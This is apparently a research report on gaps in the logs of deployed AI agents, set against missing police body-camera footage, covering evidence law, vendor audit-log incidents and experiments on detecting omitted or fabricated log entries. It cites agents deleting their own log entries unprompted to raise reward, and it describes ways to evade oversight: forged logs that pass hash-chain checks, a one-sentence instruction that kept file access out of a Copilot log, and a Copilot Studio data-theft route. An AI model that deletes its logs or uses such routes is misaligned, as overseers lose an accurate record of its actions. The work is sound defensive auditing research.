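There is little evidence on whether discipline gets officers to record. COPA (2021), Chicago's civilian police oversight office, recommended that the city's police department check whether its penalties for failing to record deterred officers. It also noted that the department's order on in-car video explicitly threatened discipline, unlike its order on body cameras. In Rio, the force published penalties but supervisors did not enforce them, and camera use rose only briefly. This suggests that the chance of getting caught matters more than the written penalty.

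### Who bears the doubt in law

When footage is missing, a court has to decide which side the uncertainty should count against. Colorado's 2020 police reform law allows it to count against the officer. If an officer fails to activate a camera when the law requires it, or tampers with the footage, a jury or investigator may, but does not have to, infer that the missing video would have shown misconduct (a "permissive inference").

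The inference does not apply in criminal proceedings against the officer, where prosecutors must still prove guilt. It also does not apply if the camera malfunctioned, but the officer must have been unaware of the fault or unable to fix it before the incident, and the agency's records must show that the officer tested the camera at the start of the shift. This gives officers a good reason to document the test, which helps investigators distinguish a broken camera from one that an officer left off.

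A separate part of the law protects defendants. If an officer wrongly failed to record what someone said, and no other recording exists, courts presume that prosecutors cannot introduce the statement through that officer's testimony. Prosecutors can try to rebut the presumption.

When footage is missing, it is fair that the doubt should usually count against the person who could have prevented it. But officers also fail to record many routine calls, so most missing videos are probably not attempts at concealment, and an automatic finding of misconduct would often be wrong. Leaving the decision to the jury is a sensible compromise.

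Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which governs lost electronic evidence in US federal civil cases, is more forgiving. It applies only when a party should have preserved information because it was involved in a lawsuit or expected one, the party lost the information by failing to take reasonable steps, and the information cannot be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the court may order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm. It can presume that the evidence was unfavourable, or tell a jury to do so, only if the party intended to deprive the other side of it, not if the party was merely careless.

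The rule's wording also suits deleted footage better than footage that never existed, because a party can't lose what it never had.

| What happened to the footage | Colorado's inference | Rule 37(e) |
|---|---|---|
| Officer broke the law by not recording | Available, unless the camera malfunctioned | Probably does not apply |
| Officer deleted it to keep it out of a lawsuit | Available | Applies, including the presumption |
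| Department carelessly lost it during a lawsuit | Probably not available | Applies, but without the presumption |
| Agency has it but withholds it | Not available | Does not apply, since nothing is lost |

Colorado's inference covers only police cameras, but Rule 37(e) covers any electronic information, including agent logs. Suppose a customer sues a firm over something its AI agent did. If the firm deleted the relevant log entries to keep them from the customer, the court could presume that they were damaging to the firm. If the firm had configured the harness never to write those entries, Rule 37(e) would probably not help the customer. A firm that expects lawsuits could therefore be safer under this rule if it logs less from the start, unless another law, such as the EU's AI Act, requires it to keep the log.

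## Gaps found in the logs of deployed AI agents

Most of the gaps that outsiders have found in commercial AI logs look like accidents, though a firm could log less in order to have less to disclose. There is much less evidence about these gaps than about missing body-camera footage. City auditors have counted how many dispatches lacked video, but no comparable count seems to exist for any company's agents in everyday use. The evidence consists of a few case reports, vendors' documentation and a survey of open-source code, which show how gaps arise but not how common they are.

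### OpenAI's missing audit events

OpenAI keeps an audit log for business customers whose software uses its models. In November 2025, its engineers split one large service into several smaller ones. They did not correctly set an environment variable, a configuration value that one of the new services needed to publish audit events. According to OpenAI's incident report, that service then dropped the audit events for the functions it had taken over.

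The system logged its failed attempts to write to the queue that carries audit events. But an unrelated fault had disrupted monitoring of that queue, and OpenAI had no alert for a drop in the number of events. It learned of the problem from customers. Engineers opened an incident at 16:47 on 19 February 2026 and deployed a fix at 19:04, after the gap had lasted about three months.

The missing entries were for 18 types of administrative event, such as creating an API key (the credential a customer's software uses to reach the models), adding a user or changing a rate limit. A complete log would not have shown what any agent did, but it would have shown who gave software access to the models, which an investigator may need to know when tracing an agent back to a person.

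OpenAI could restore only part of the log. It asked Microsoft's cloud division, Azure, for a detailed history of database changes, but Azure had none, and OpenAI's own data pipelines had not stored every change. The engineers rebuilt what they could from other data, but the rebuilt entries do not show who acted, from which internet address or with which key. For six event types, they show only the latest change to each item. If someone had raised a project's rate limit in December and lowered it in January, the rebuilt log would contain only the January change.

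OpenAI has since added monitoring for unexpected drops in each type of event, and now also stores the details of who took each action in a second location. It advised customers to check their own identity and change-management logs for the affected months. This is sensible because OpenAI does not write those logs, so its fault could not have affected them.

### Two gaps in Microsoft's Copilot

Copilot Studio is a Microsoft product that companies use to build agents. Microsoft's documentation lists the administrative actions logged by default. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes a test of that list. The researchers created an agent in August 2025, changed its settings, waited 24 hours and searched the audit log. Four documented actions were missing: changing how users log in to an agent, changing the settings of App Insights (a service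 that can store the agent's conversations), sharing the agent and publishing a new version.

Together, these gaps could have hidden a data theft. Someone with editing rights could have removed the login requirement, turned off conversation logging, published the altered agent and questioned it as an anonymous visitor. The visits would have left no entry either, because Microsoft logs Copilot interactions only for logged-in users. Datadog, which sells software for detecting such tampering, does not report that anyone did this.

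Microsoft reproduced the problem, rated it "important" and fixed it by early October. But in November, Datadog found that changes to login and App Insights settings were again missing from the log, or appeared only some of the time. Microsoft promised another fix, then said in March 2026 that its engineers could not reproduce the fault. The problem remained when Datadog published its findings on 10 March. Because the gap is intermittent, an auditor who sees one change logged cannot assume that the next one will be.

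Datadog originally reported a fifth missing event. Microsoft replied that it was logging this event as intended, and changed its documentation to match. Microsoft may well be right, but its reply shows that a vendor can also make a log complete by shortening the list of events it should contain. Kansas City's police managers similarly discussed reducing the number of calls that officers must record.

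The second gap affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. Zack Korman, who works for the security-training company Pistachio, describes it in *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*. When a user asked Copilot to summarise a file, the audit log normally showed that Copilot had opened the file for the user. In July 2025 Korman found that if the user also asked Copilot not to link to the file, the log did not show the access.

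Accounts of what remained in the log differ. Korman calls it empty, and heise online's *AI assistant* describes an empty log entry. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) explains more specifically that the log had an entry for the conversation, but the entry did not name the file. If so, the failure was closer to a muted camera than to one that never started. An investigator could have seen that an employee used Copilot, but not which document it read. The file name may have been missing because Microsoft's software took names from the links in Copilot's answer instead of from the files Copilot opened.

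This is the case most like an officer's control over a body camera. The person whose access the log was supposed to record could keep that access out of the log with one sentence at the moment of access. But the same gap also occurred by chance. Korman discovered it while testing a feature of his company's own product, when he noticed that the log was unreliable. A missing file name was therefore weak evidence that an employee had tried to hide something.

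Microsoft rated this flaw "important" too, and told Korman that a full fix would arrive on 17 August. It did not assign the flaw a number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, because customers did not have to install anything. According to Korman, the company also said it had no plans to tell customers. He later learned that Michael Bargury, of the security company Zenity, had reported the same problem a year earlier.

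Microsoft's reasoning makes sense for most software flaws, since an automatic fix leaves customers with nothing to do. It is much less convincing for a fault in a log, because the fix does not repair the old entries, and a customer who doesn't know about the fault has no reason to check them against another source.

### What open-source harnesses record

In the Microsoft and OpenAI cases, a vendor writes the records of its customers' activity. For coding agents, the harness writes the log, as Dai and colleagues found in all sixteen open-source frameworks they studied. They also asked whether any of these frameworks kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness.

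None of the sixteen did. Thirteen kept nothing of the kind, and the other three kept only a log that the harness could append to but not edit. One of those three logs had a checksum, which the harness calculated itself.

A language model scored each framework by reading its source code three times, and had to quote a file and line for every verdict. A model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen frameworks and differed only on whether the other deserved partial credit. Human reviewers did not check this question. On other features, they agreed with 26 of the 33 verdicts they sampled, just below the researchers' standard of 80 per cent.

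The finding that none of the sixteen frameworks had independent records is probably right, since both models produced the same result and developers of a framework with such records would probably advertise them. But it covers only software with public source code. The sixteen include OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI but not Anthropic's Claude Code. Four had five or fewer code changes in the previous year, so they may have had few users.

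SWE-agent's records were often incomplete. Dai and colleagues ran the unmodified harness 28 times with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and compared its records with a log kept outside it. In 19 runs, the record lacked at least one tool call that the model had made. In total, 37 of 412 calls (9 per cent) were missing. In 21 of these cases, the model had sent several calls in one reply, which SWE-agent does not allow. In another 14, it had added an argument that SWE-agent rejects. The researchers could not explain the other two.

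SWE-agent refused nearly all of the missing calls, so those actions were attempted but not completed. The gap would matter little to an investigator who wanted to know which files the agent had changed, but one who wanted to know whether it had tried to do something forbidden could miss the only evidence.

The number of misleading records also depended on the model. Dai and colleagues ran the same fourteen tasks with models from three companies:

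| Model running SWE-agent | Misleading records |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4 of 28 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 12 of 28 |
| GPT-5.5 | 15 of 28 |

A customer who switched models could therefore triple the number of misleading records without changing the harness. The researchers' automated comparison ignores very small differences and found only 15 of the 19 incomplete GPT-5.5 records, so the last figure is slightly too low.

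Across the five harnesses tested, 33 of 365 unaltered records (9 per cent) would have misled a reader. That average is a poor guide to any particular product, because 31 of the 33 came from SWE-agent, where they made up 37 per cent of the records. The other four harnesses produced two misleading records out of 281, less than 1 per cent.

### Sessions that customers' logs leave out

Vendors also deliberately leave some agent activity out of customers' logs, and usually document the omission. For example, in March 2026, Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* warned that the activity of Cowork, an agent for office tasks, did not appear in audit logs, data exports or the Compliance API, which lets customers download records of how their staff use Claude. The page told organisations that needed audit trails not to enable Cowork for regulated work.

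The warning was honest, but Cowork was on by default, so an administrator who had not read the page could have had staff using an agent with no central log of its conversations. The history stayed on each employee's computer, and administrators could not export it. They could collect data on usage and tool activity through OpenTelemetry, a standard way of sending operating data to monitoring software, but Anthropic said this did not replace audit logging.

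Anthropic has since closed most of this gap. *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announced that both products' sessions would appear in the Compliance API, and Anthropic's current help page lists Cowork as covered. However, Anthropic's *Access the Compliance API* offers the service to Enterprise and Claude Platform customers and does not mention the Team plan, which also includes Cowork.

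For sessions on employees' computers, Anthropic builds the transcript from the requests that reach its servers, so an employee cannot prevent a record by deleting a local file. The transcript still depends on Anthropic, which also makes the harness. It shows what Claude was asked and what it returned, and may omit other activity on the computer.

Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* lists the sessions still missing from the Compliance API in November 2026. They include Claude Code sessions that run in the cloud and those that use an API key instead of the employee's company login. An employee with both a key and a login could choose, for each session, whether the API receives a transcript. This is much closer to a police officer's discretion over recording than anything in SWE-agent's code, although the employee may have picked the key for convenience.

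Customers can create gaps through their settings or their own download programs. According to Anthropic's training course, Anthropic captures transcripts from employees' computers only while the Compliance API is on. On an Enterprise plan, the organisation's primary owner has to enable it, and sessions that ended before then never appear. A download program that requests only sessions active since its last run can permanently miss one that Anthropic's system was still indexing. Anthropic advises customers to make the time periods covered by these requests overlap.

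Other gaps come from contracts. Under zero data retention, a vendor agrees not to keep the content of a customer's sessions. Anthropic's *Zero data retention* describes this as an option that Anthropic must enable separately for qualified accounts. A law firm or hospital may have good reason to want it, since a vendor can't leak or hand over data it doesn't hold.

A zero-retention agreement makes auditing harder than it needs to be. If an auditor requests a session covered by one, the Compliance API returns the same "not found" error as for a session that has expired, belongs to another organisation or never existed. The auditor therefore cannot tell a contractual gap from an incorrect session ID. Victoria Police avoids this problem by keeping metadata after it deletes footage. A vendor could similarly keep the time and user of each session without its content, if the customer agreed.

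The label "not captured", which Anthropic puts on some individual messages, is also ambiguous. Anthropic uses it both when no content is available and when its data-handling policies prevent it from releasing content it may hold. A customer who sees the label therefore cannot tell whether there is any content to request. Withheld records can sometimes be obtained later, as when local prosecutors in Minneapolis eventually got the footage that federal agencies had withheld from them.

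Sampling may also be part of a service agreement or a setting that the customer controls. Suppose a system keeps one session in ten at random, and 30 of a company's 10,000 sessions break a rule. The log will contain about three of the 30, enough to suggest a problem. But if a customer complains about one session, there is a 90 per cent chance that no record of it exists.

### Faults and choices

The documented gaps fall into four groups by cause, though some of them have more than one.

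| Gap | Cause | Who had discretion |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's administrative events | Fault | Nobody chose the gap |
| Copilot Studio's administrative events | Fault, as far as is known | Nobody, as far as is known |
| File names in Microsoft 365 Copilot's log | Fault | Users who knew of it could exploit it |
| SWE-agent's refused calls | Design, probably by oversight | The developers |
| Cowork before the Compliance API covered it | Design | Anthropic; customers could turn Cowork off |
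| Claude Code sessions with an API key | Design | Anthropic, and employees who have a key |
| Sessions from before a customer enabled capture | Setting | The customer's primary owner |
| Zero data retention | Contract | The customer and the vendor |
| Sampling | Setting or contract | Whoever sets the rate |

A fault can leave a gap in the logs even when no one has a motive to create one. OpenAI had nothing obvious to gain from losing its customers' audit events, yet the loss was as complete as if someone had caused it deliberately.

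Even when a fault causes the gap, companies' choices still matter, because they decide how hard to look for faults and whom to tell. OpenAI had no alert on event volume. Microsoft decided not to notify the customers whose logs were wrong. These choices probably affect how much evidence is lost, since a missing log entry seldom causes a problem that users notice and can go undetected for months.

Outsiders found all four of the gaps that came from faults or oversights. OpenAI's customers reported the missing events, Datadog and Korman performed actions and then looked for them in the logs, and Dai and colleagues kept a separate log. Vendors may have found other gaps and fixed them without disclosing them, so the published cases are not enough to tell whether faults or deliberate choices cause more of the missing entries.

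AI companies also use agents internally, where no customers would notice a missing log entry. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes monitoring of its internal AI traffic in several layers, from automated checks to investigation and human response. An agent session that this monitoring misses may still have a complete log, so evidence of unmonitored sessions does not show that logs are missing.

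### What EU law will require

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically (Article 12). Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months (Article 19), and so must organisations that use the systems (Article 26(6)). Other laws can change the six-month period.

According to Zhao, Article 12 applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in Annex I products. Articles 19 and 26(6) are in the same chapter, so they should follow the same timetable. These duties will usually not apply to an ordinary coding assistant or email agent unless someone uses it for a high-risk purpose.

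Article 12 of the Act lists purposes for the logs of high-risk systems, such as identifying risks and monitoring the system in use, but it sets minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. It does not require anyone outside the provider's control to keep a second record, or anyone to test whether the log is complete.

The six-month rule also applies only to entries that exist, so if a fault like OpenAI's affected a high-risk system, the provider could follow the rule and still have no record of the dropped events. A regulator might argue that a system that loses events for three months does not meet Article 12, but the wording does not make clear how reliable the recording has to be.

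An organisation that uses a high-risk system must keep any logs it controls, even if its vendor keeps nothing under a zero-retention arrangement. But if the vendor would have held the only log, the organisation may control no logs.

The new EU Product Liability Directive, which covers software, gives companies a stronger reason to produce their records. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If an injured person presents a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence that it has. If the company fails to do so, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective, though the company can try to rebut this. Unlike Rule 37(e) in the United States, Article 10 does not require proof that the company meant to deprive the other side of the evidence.

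The directive covers harm such as injury and damage to private property, so it would not help a firm whose agent leaked a commercial secret. A company also cannot disclose log entries that its software never recorded. The directive partly addresses this by presuming a defect when a product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the harm in question. Its recitals count the lack of a legally required logging function as such a breach. Even where the law did not require logging, a court can presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, but the claimant must still show that a defect is likely, possibly without a log.

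## Controlled tests of finding omissions in agent records

In everyday use, nobody can say how many missing log entries a check has overlooked, because nobody has a full list of what the agent did. *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a June 2026 survey of research on agent records, found that no measure of a log's completeness was available yet. It suggests running agents in a controlled setting where a reference system records everything, then scoring other logs against that record.

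In *Hearsay*, which first appeared in September 2026, Dai and colleagues similarly produced logs with known errors and tried three ways of finding them: a seal that the harness puts on its own log, a reader who studies the log, and a second record outside the harness.

### Logs with known errors

The experiment used five harnesses for coding agents. Three are products (aider, cline and opencode) and two are research tools (SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent). Each harness ran fourteen programming tasks twice, with a limit of seven minutes per run. Eight tasks recreated faults from real production incidents, such as a "dry run" option that changes data when it should only simulate the change. The other six came from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software bugs.

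Dai and colleagues ran all the tasks with both Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4, for 140 runs per model. They later added 84 runs with GPT-5.5 on three of the harnesses.

Altered copies were made of 115 logs from the Claude runs, with one change in each. An entry was removed from 46 copies and rewritten in 28, for example to turn a failed test into a passed one. The other 41 had an added entry for something that never happened.

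Clumsy changes would have made the test too easy, so the researchers showed a Claude model each original next to its altered copy and improved their alteration program until the model could no longer reliably pick the altered one. The model's accuracy fell from 84 to 58 per cent over five rounds of repairs. A DeepSeek model still scored 61 per cent, which is slightly but reliably better than guessing.

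### What a seal can catch

A seal is a hash chain or signature that the harness computes over its own log. To test one, Dai and colleagues gave aider a hash chain and then made it write false logs. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply. In another 14 it added a closing statement that every test had passed, which the model had never written. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

A test of deleting an entry after it was written had the opposite result. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (Fernandez, 2026) examined a log of human decisions about whether halted agents may resume. The log used a keyed hash chain, in which nobody can compute a valid fingerprint without a secret key. Fernandez removed the middle entry from a ten-entry log in 100 trials, and the check detected the deletion every time.

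Both results hold because the entries went missing at different times. Suppose a harness writes entries A, B and C in a hash chain. If someone deletes B afterwards, C still carries B's fingerprint, which doesn't match A, so the check fails. If the harness never writes B, C carries A's fingerprint and the chain is valid. A key makes no difference in the second case, because the harness has the key and can compute a valid fingerprint for whatever it writes. The second case is a practical example of the limit that Zhao proved.

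The deletion test was also fairly easy, since it removed a middle entry and assumed an attacker without the key. Deleting the last entry is harder to detect. *Agent Flight Recorder* tested deletions at ten positions in a log of 10,000 entries. A plain hash chain caught nine but missed the deletion of the last entry, because no later entry carried its fingerprint. When the system also computed a joint fingerprint for every batch of 100 entries, it caught all ten.

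Seals are still worth having because agents sometimes delete entries. Theodoro cites research in which agents deleted their own log entries when asked, and also unprompted when this raised their reward. A seal would expose those deletions if the agent could not recompute it.

### What readers notice

Dai and colleagues gave the logs to Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each model also received the output of the failing test from before the run and the changes made to the code by the end of the run, neither of which the harness had written.

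With the log, Claude identified what had been wrong with the code in 91 per cent of runs, DeepSeek in 81 per cent and Gemini in 74 per cent. None of them exceeded 17 per cent when they had only the final code. A log can therefore be very useful to an investigator even if nobody has verified it.

Noticing that someone had altered the log was much harder. Twenty volunteers also tried, with three people judging each copy and the majority deciding.

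| Reader | Unaltered logs flagged | Altered logs flagged | Logs with an omission flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5% | 49% | 39% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 20% | 49% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42% | 85% | 83% |
| Human majority | 10% | 37% | 35% |

Gemini found the most alterations, but only by flagging many logs, including two in five of the unaltered ones. Claude had the best balance between finding alterations and avoiding false alarms. DeepSeek flagged logs with an omission hardly more often than unaltered ones, so its flags gave an auditor almost no help in judging whether an entry was missing.

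Even Claude's results would be awkward to use. If 50 of an auditor's 1,000 logs were altered, Claude would, at these rates, flag about 24 of them and 49 of the unaltered logs. About two-thirds of the flags would be false, and Claude would miss about 26 altered logs.

The researchers then asked Claude and DeepSeek directly whether the false aider logs, and 14 honest logs of the same tasks, were faithful accounts of the runs. Neither model could tell the logs with a missing reply from the honest ones. Claude called 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of the 13 honest logs for which it gave a usable answer. DeepSeek called 8 of the 14 logs with a missing reply unfaithful, and 11 of the 14 honest ones.

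Claude did much better with the invented statement about passing tests, which it caught in all 14 logs. The statement described a test run, but the log contained no output from one, so Claude could detect the mismatch. DeepSeek flagged 11 of the 14, but it also flagged 11 of the honest logs. Claude's success also depended on the question. When the researchers asked it only what had happened in the run, it quoted the invented statement as the agent's own report every time.

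Asking a model how well the evidence supports its answer doesn't solve the problem. The models had to quote evidence and label whether each quotation rested on anything besides the agent's own words. The researchers then used a fixed rule to trace each quotation to whoever wrote it. Claude labelled 87 per cent of its quotations as having such support, but only 69 per cent had it under the rule. The gap was wider for Gemini (96 against 41 per cent) and DeepSeek (94 against 48 per cent). Even the lower figures overstate the support, because they count tool output that the harness had filed. Only 16 to 22 per cent of the quotations came from material that the harness had not written.

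### A second record outside the harness

Dai and colleagues recorded agents' activity using software that the harness did not control. Every harness has to call a model, so a proxy between the two saved every request and reply. An agent can affect a computer only by running programs and changing files, so another logger recorded every process start and file change. Both wrote to a database that accepted new rows but refused edits and deletions, and a public service timestamped the database's latest fingerprint.

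They then reconciled this outside record with the agent log in both directions. In the aider runs with an invented statement, they looked up each log entry in the outside record. The statement had no match because the proxy had saved nothing after the model's real reply. Where aider had left out a reply, this search found nothing wrong, because every entry in the log was genuine. They found the missing reply by looking up each item from the outside record in the log. Together, the two searches caught all 28 false logs that had passed the hash-chain check.

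Searching only for omissions is much less effective. On the 115 altered copies from the Claude runs, the comparison found 98 alterations. Of the 17 it missed, 15 were in SWE-agent logs, where the researchers had searched only for omissions. Access to the unaltered original also made the test easier.

A real auditor has no original log to compare with and needs rules that work on unfamiliar logs. The researchers tested this on altered logs from the DeepSeek runs, which they had not used to write the rules for dividing a log into entries. For the GPT-5.5 runs, they finalized every rule before the first run.

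| Test | Omissions found | Rewrites found | Fabrications found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek runs, five harnesses | 43 of 44 | 28 of 28 | 38 of 43 | 109 of 115 |
| GPT-5.5 runs, three harnesses | 29 of 30 | 16 of 17 | 19 of 19 | 64 of 66 |

The false-alarm rate on the DeepSeek runs is less impressive. Some log entries legitimately have no match in the model traffic, so the comparison needs a list of exemptions. With the exemptions the researchers had named beforehand, it flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered logs, or 32 per cent. Most of these false alarms occurred because, when a run ends, the harness logs the last tool's output but doesn't send it to the model, so it never passes through the proxy. The researchers had exempted this output beforehand for one log format and later did the same for two others. With the full list, the comparison flagged only one log, but that figure is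 too favourable because they had written part of the list after reading these logs.

The GPT-5.5 runs are a better test of false alarms because the researchers could not adjust the exemptions afterwards. The comparison flagged none of the 84 unaltered logs as containing an invented or rewritten entry, though with a sample of that size the true false-alarm rate could still be about 4 per cent. The search for omissions flagged 15 of the 84, all of them SWE-agent logs that really had lost tool calls.

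A comparison that never raised an alarm would also have scored zero, so the researchers compared each of 199 unaltered logs with the outside record of a different task. Every log raised alarms.

They later ran cline and opencode with GPT-5.5 under the same rules. The comparison found 52 of 56 alterations and raised no alarms for invented or rewritten entries in the 56 unaltered logs. The scoring program had counted only three of opencode's eight omissions as found because it could not properly read opencode's exported database. Without a correction for this, the total would be 47.

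The researchers also gave a model the comparison rules and asked it to defeat them. It found one weakness, which they fixed, and every attempt in a second round failed.

### When the harness also misleads the model

The proxy saves what the harness sends the model, which may be false. Dai and colleagues tested this by modifying mini-swe-agent to change a failing test result into a passing one before either the model or the log received it. Eleven of the 14 runs had a failing result to change. In those runs, the model traffic and the log contained the same false result, so comparing them did not reveal the change.

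The record of processes revealed the change. When a program finishes, it returns an exit code to the operating system, and a test program normally returns zero only if the tests pass. By this stage the outside logger was saving exit codes, so the researchers could compare them with the results in the log. The comparison caught all 11 false results and raised no alarms in 14 normal runs.

In this experiment, Claude did worse with the outside record. The agent fixed the fault in 12 of the 14 runs despite the false results. In the other two, Claude correctly reported that the fault remained when it had only the log, but reported it as fixed when it also had the outside record. Two runs are too few to estimate how often this would happen, but an accurate copy of a false message can look like independent confirmation that the message is true.

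*ExecWeave* (2026) describes a system for linking agent logs to operating-system activity. It explains that an application's log may hold only a declaration that something happened, which doesn't establish that it did. Observing the operating system can establish the effect, but may not show which request led to it. An auditor who wants to know what happened and why therefore needs records from both places.

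Exit codes contain very little information, like a dispatch record that shows an officer attended a job but not what the officer did there. If a harness changed a sales figure in a program's final output, the exit code would stay the same. The proxy would not reveal the change either, because final outputs do not go back to the model. In the 84 GPT-5.5 runs, the comparison missed one rewrite, which was in a final output.

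### Checking the operator

The operator (whoever runs the sandbox) controls the outside record and could rewrite it. Dai and colleagues assumed that the operator was honest, but they could check part of that assumption because the model's provider stores its own copy of each call, which the operator cannot change. They retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 calls from the 84 GPT-5.5 runs, and every one matched the proxy's record byte for byte. Both searches gave the same results on the provider's copies.

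This check covers only the model traffic. The provider has no record of processes or files, so it could not have confirmed the exit codes that exposed the false test results. The copies may also be hard to get. When the researchers added cline and opencode, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls, although all of those matched. They had collected the original 708 within 24 hours, but an auditor may not ask for copies until months later. A customer with a zero-retention agreement would probably find none. If one company supplies both the model and the harness, its copies are independent of the customer but not of the harness developer.

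The operator also has to make sure that no traffic bypasses the proxy. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers blocked every other network connection, and none got through in any run. This is practical for an agent that only edits code. An agent that browses the web or sends email needs other connections, and each would need its own gateway log.

The 84 GPT-5.5 runs were also short, averaging about eight model calls each, while *Agent Flight Recorder* describes agents that make thousands of tool calls over hours or days. All fourteen tasks involved fixing code, and one research team ran all the tests. The results are strong evidence that the comparison can find missing entries, but weaker evidence about how often it would find them in a large company.

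The overhead of keeping an outside record looks manageable. The record needs to be about 1.08 times the size of the logs it checks. In practice it was 2.78 times their size, because two of the harnesses rewrite their whole log at every step and the researchers kept every version. Storing only the changes would have cut that to 1.95 times. The proxy typically added about a millisecond to each call. Each log format also needs its own rule for dividing the log into entries, but these took only 15 to 26 lines of code.

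### Losing entries under load

An outside record can lose entries as well, especially on a busy system, and the comparison may then raise false alarms or miss omissions.

Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, measured these losses in a log of agents' actions and the decisions to allow them. When actions arrived one at a time, the log was complete. When several processes wrote at once, it lost entries:

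| Processes writing at once | Entries lost |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9.7% |
| 4 | 21.9% |
| 8 | 31.3% |

The test also produced 12 damaged lines. The program that read the log skipped them without warning, so only a separate check would have revealed them. Jing fixed the losses by adding a file lock, which makes the processes take turns, and forcing each entry onto the disk. After that the log lost nothing, even with eight processes, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. Fernandez used a lock from the start, and that log kept all 800 entries from 16 simultaneous writers. Testing either log with one agent at a time would not have shown whether it needed a lock.

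Records of operating-system activity can also be incomplete. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (2026) found that widely used monitoring tools lost considerable data when they tracked many system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system. On a busy machine, an auditor might therefore lack the process record that would expose a false test result.

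Some log entries are lost because of a deliberate choice about how to handle logging failures. *No Decision Without a Record* describes NovaFabric, a system for recording agents that never delays the agent for logging. If NovaFabric can't reach the log store, it drops entries under a stated policy. The same paper mentions a gateway for language models whose first audit queue silently lost data in production. Requiring the record to be stored before the agent acts avoids such losses, but then every logging fault interrupts the agent's work.

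An overloaded logger may well lose entries in blocks, which can mislead anyone who estimates the number of missing actions from several incomplete logs. When Theodoro simulated losses in blocks, the usual 95 per cent interval contained the true number of actions only 56 per cent of the time. A wider interval contained it 95 per cent of the time on a second set of simulated losses. The logs also need shared identifiers. When Theodoro matched entries by what they described, without an exact identifier, the share of intervals containing the true number fell from 95 per cent to 89 per cent in one test and to 40 per cent in another.

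## Which camera audit methods work for AI agents

Of the police audit methods, matching video to dispatch records transfers best to AI agents. An auditor can compare an agent's log with an outside record of the same actions. Police auditors had to check a sample partly by hand, but software can often match all of an agent's actions. Like dispatch matching, this comparison misses any action that is absent from both records.

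| Camera method | Agent equivalent | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching video to dispatch records | Reconciliation with a gateway, authorization or recipient log | Actions missing from either record | Actions missing from both |
| Power-cycling data | Heartbeats, sequence numbers, alerts on falling volume | Logging that stops, or loses numbered entries | Actions that never reached the logger |
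| Colleagues' cameras | Recipients' records, providers' copies, bills | Actions that avoided the gateway, unlogged model calls | Actions involving parties the auditor doesn't know to ask |
| Automatic activation | Logging at a point the agent must pass | Actions the harness fails to log | Actions by any other route |
| Test video at the start of a shift | Planted test actions | Tools and settings that produce no log entry | Unknown routes, intermittent faults |

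### Choosing a second record

A mail gateway's log shows which emails left the firm through it. An authorization server's log shows which permissions were granted, so it can reveal an email that nobody approved, but a permission with no matching email may just be one the agent never used. A recipient's log shows which emails arrived, including any that bypassed the gateway.

A gateway log is useful only if the agent's traffic goes through the gateway. *Tracing the Messy Middle* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) followed four coding agents for 93 days. The agents' own logs held 6,775 requests to models, but the gateway had recorded only 91. The other 98.7 per cent used subscription logins, which bypassed the gateway. An auditor who only checked the gateway's 91 requests against the agents' logs could have missed the requests that bypassed the gateway.

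An auditor can also compare the log with changes in the agent's surroundings, such as new or altered files. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes a test that a log passes if every change matches an entry for an approved action and every such entry matches a change. This test can reveal changes made by a script that bypassed the gateway. It misses actions that change nothing, such as reading a confidential file, and changes that the agent later undid. In the proposal, the software that runs the agent reports both the changes and the entries, so an independent audit would need someone else to record the state of the files before and after the agent runs.

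### A worked reconciliation

Suppose a mail gateway recorded 2,000 emails from an agent's account in a month, the agent's log recorded 1,940, and 1,900 appear in both. Then 100 emails are only in the gateway's record and 40 are only in the log.

The log therefore lacks 100, or 5 per cent, of the emails the gateway recorded. Some may be real omissions, such as emails from a script that the harness logged as one command. Others may have come from a person using the same account. Sorting the missing emails by time, recipient and sending program should help explain the gap. A logging fault is likely if 90 of them were sent during one afternoon. If 90 went to the same outside address, the auditor should find out why.

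The 40 emails that appear only in the log could be fabrications, but they could also have more ordinary explanations. The harness may have logged emails that failed to send, or the emails may have left by another route. The log may also contain duplicates. *TokTier* (2026), a paper on speeding up model servers, collected session logs from two coding tools and had to remove 26,578 duplicated or replayed calls, 14.7 per cent of the data from one tool.

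Some emails may be in neither record. The log holds 95 per cent of the emails that the gateway recorded. If it also holds 95 per cent of those that the gateway missed, the 40 emails found only in the log are 95 per cent of about 42, so about two emails are in neither record. Multiplying the two unmatched counts and dividing by the number of matches gives the same answer: 100 × 40 / 1,900 ≈ 2.1.

This calculation assumes that the two records miss emails independently. If they don't, the estimate can be far too low. Suppose the agent also ran a script that sent 300 emails through an outside webmail service. The harness logged only the command that started the script, and the gateway recorded nothing. The auditor still has 1,900 matches, with 100 unmatched emails in one record and 40 in the other, so the estimate of emails missing from both is still two, when the true number is about 302.

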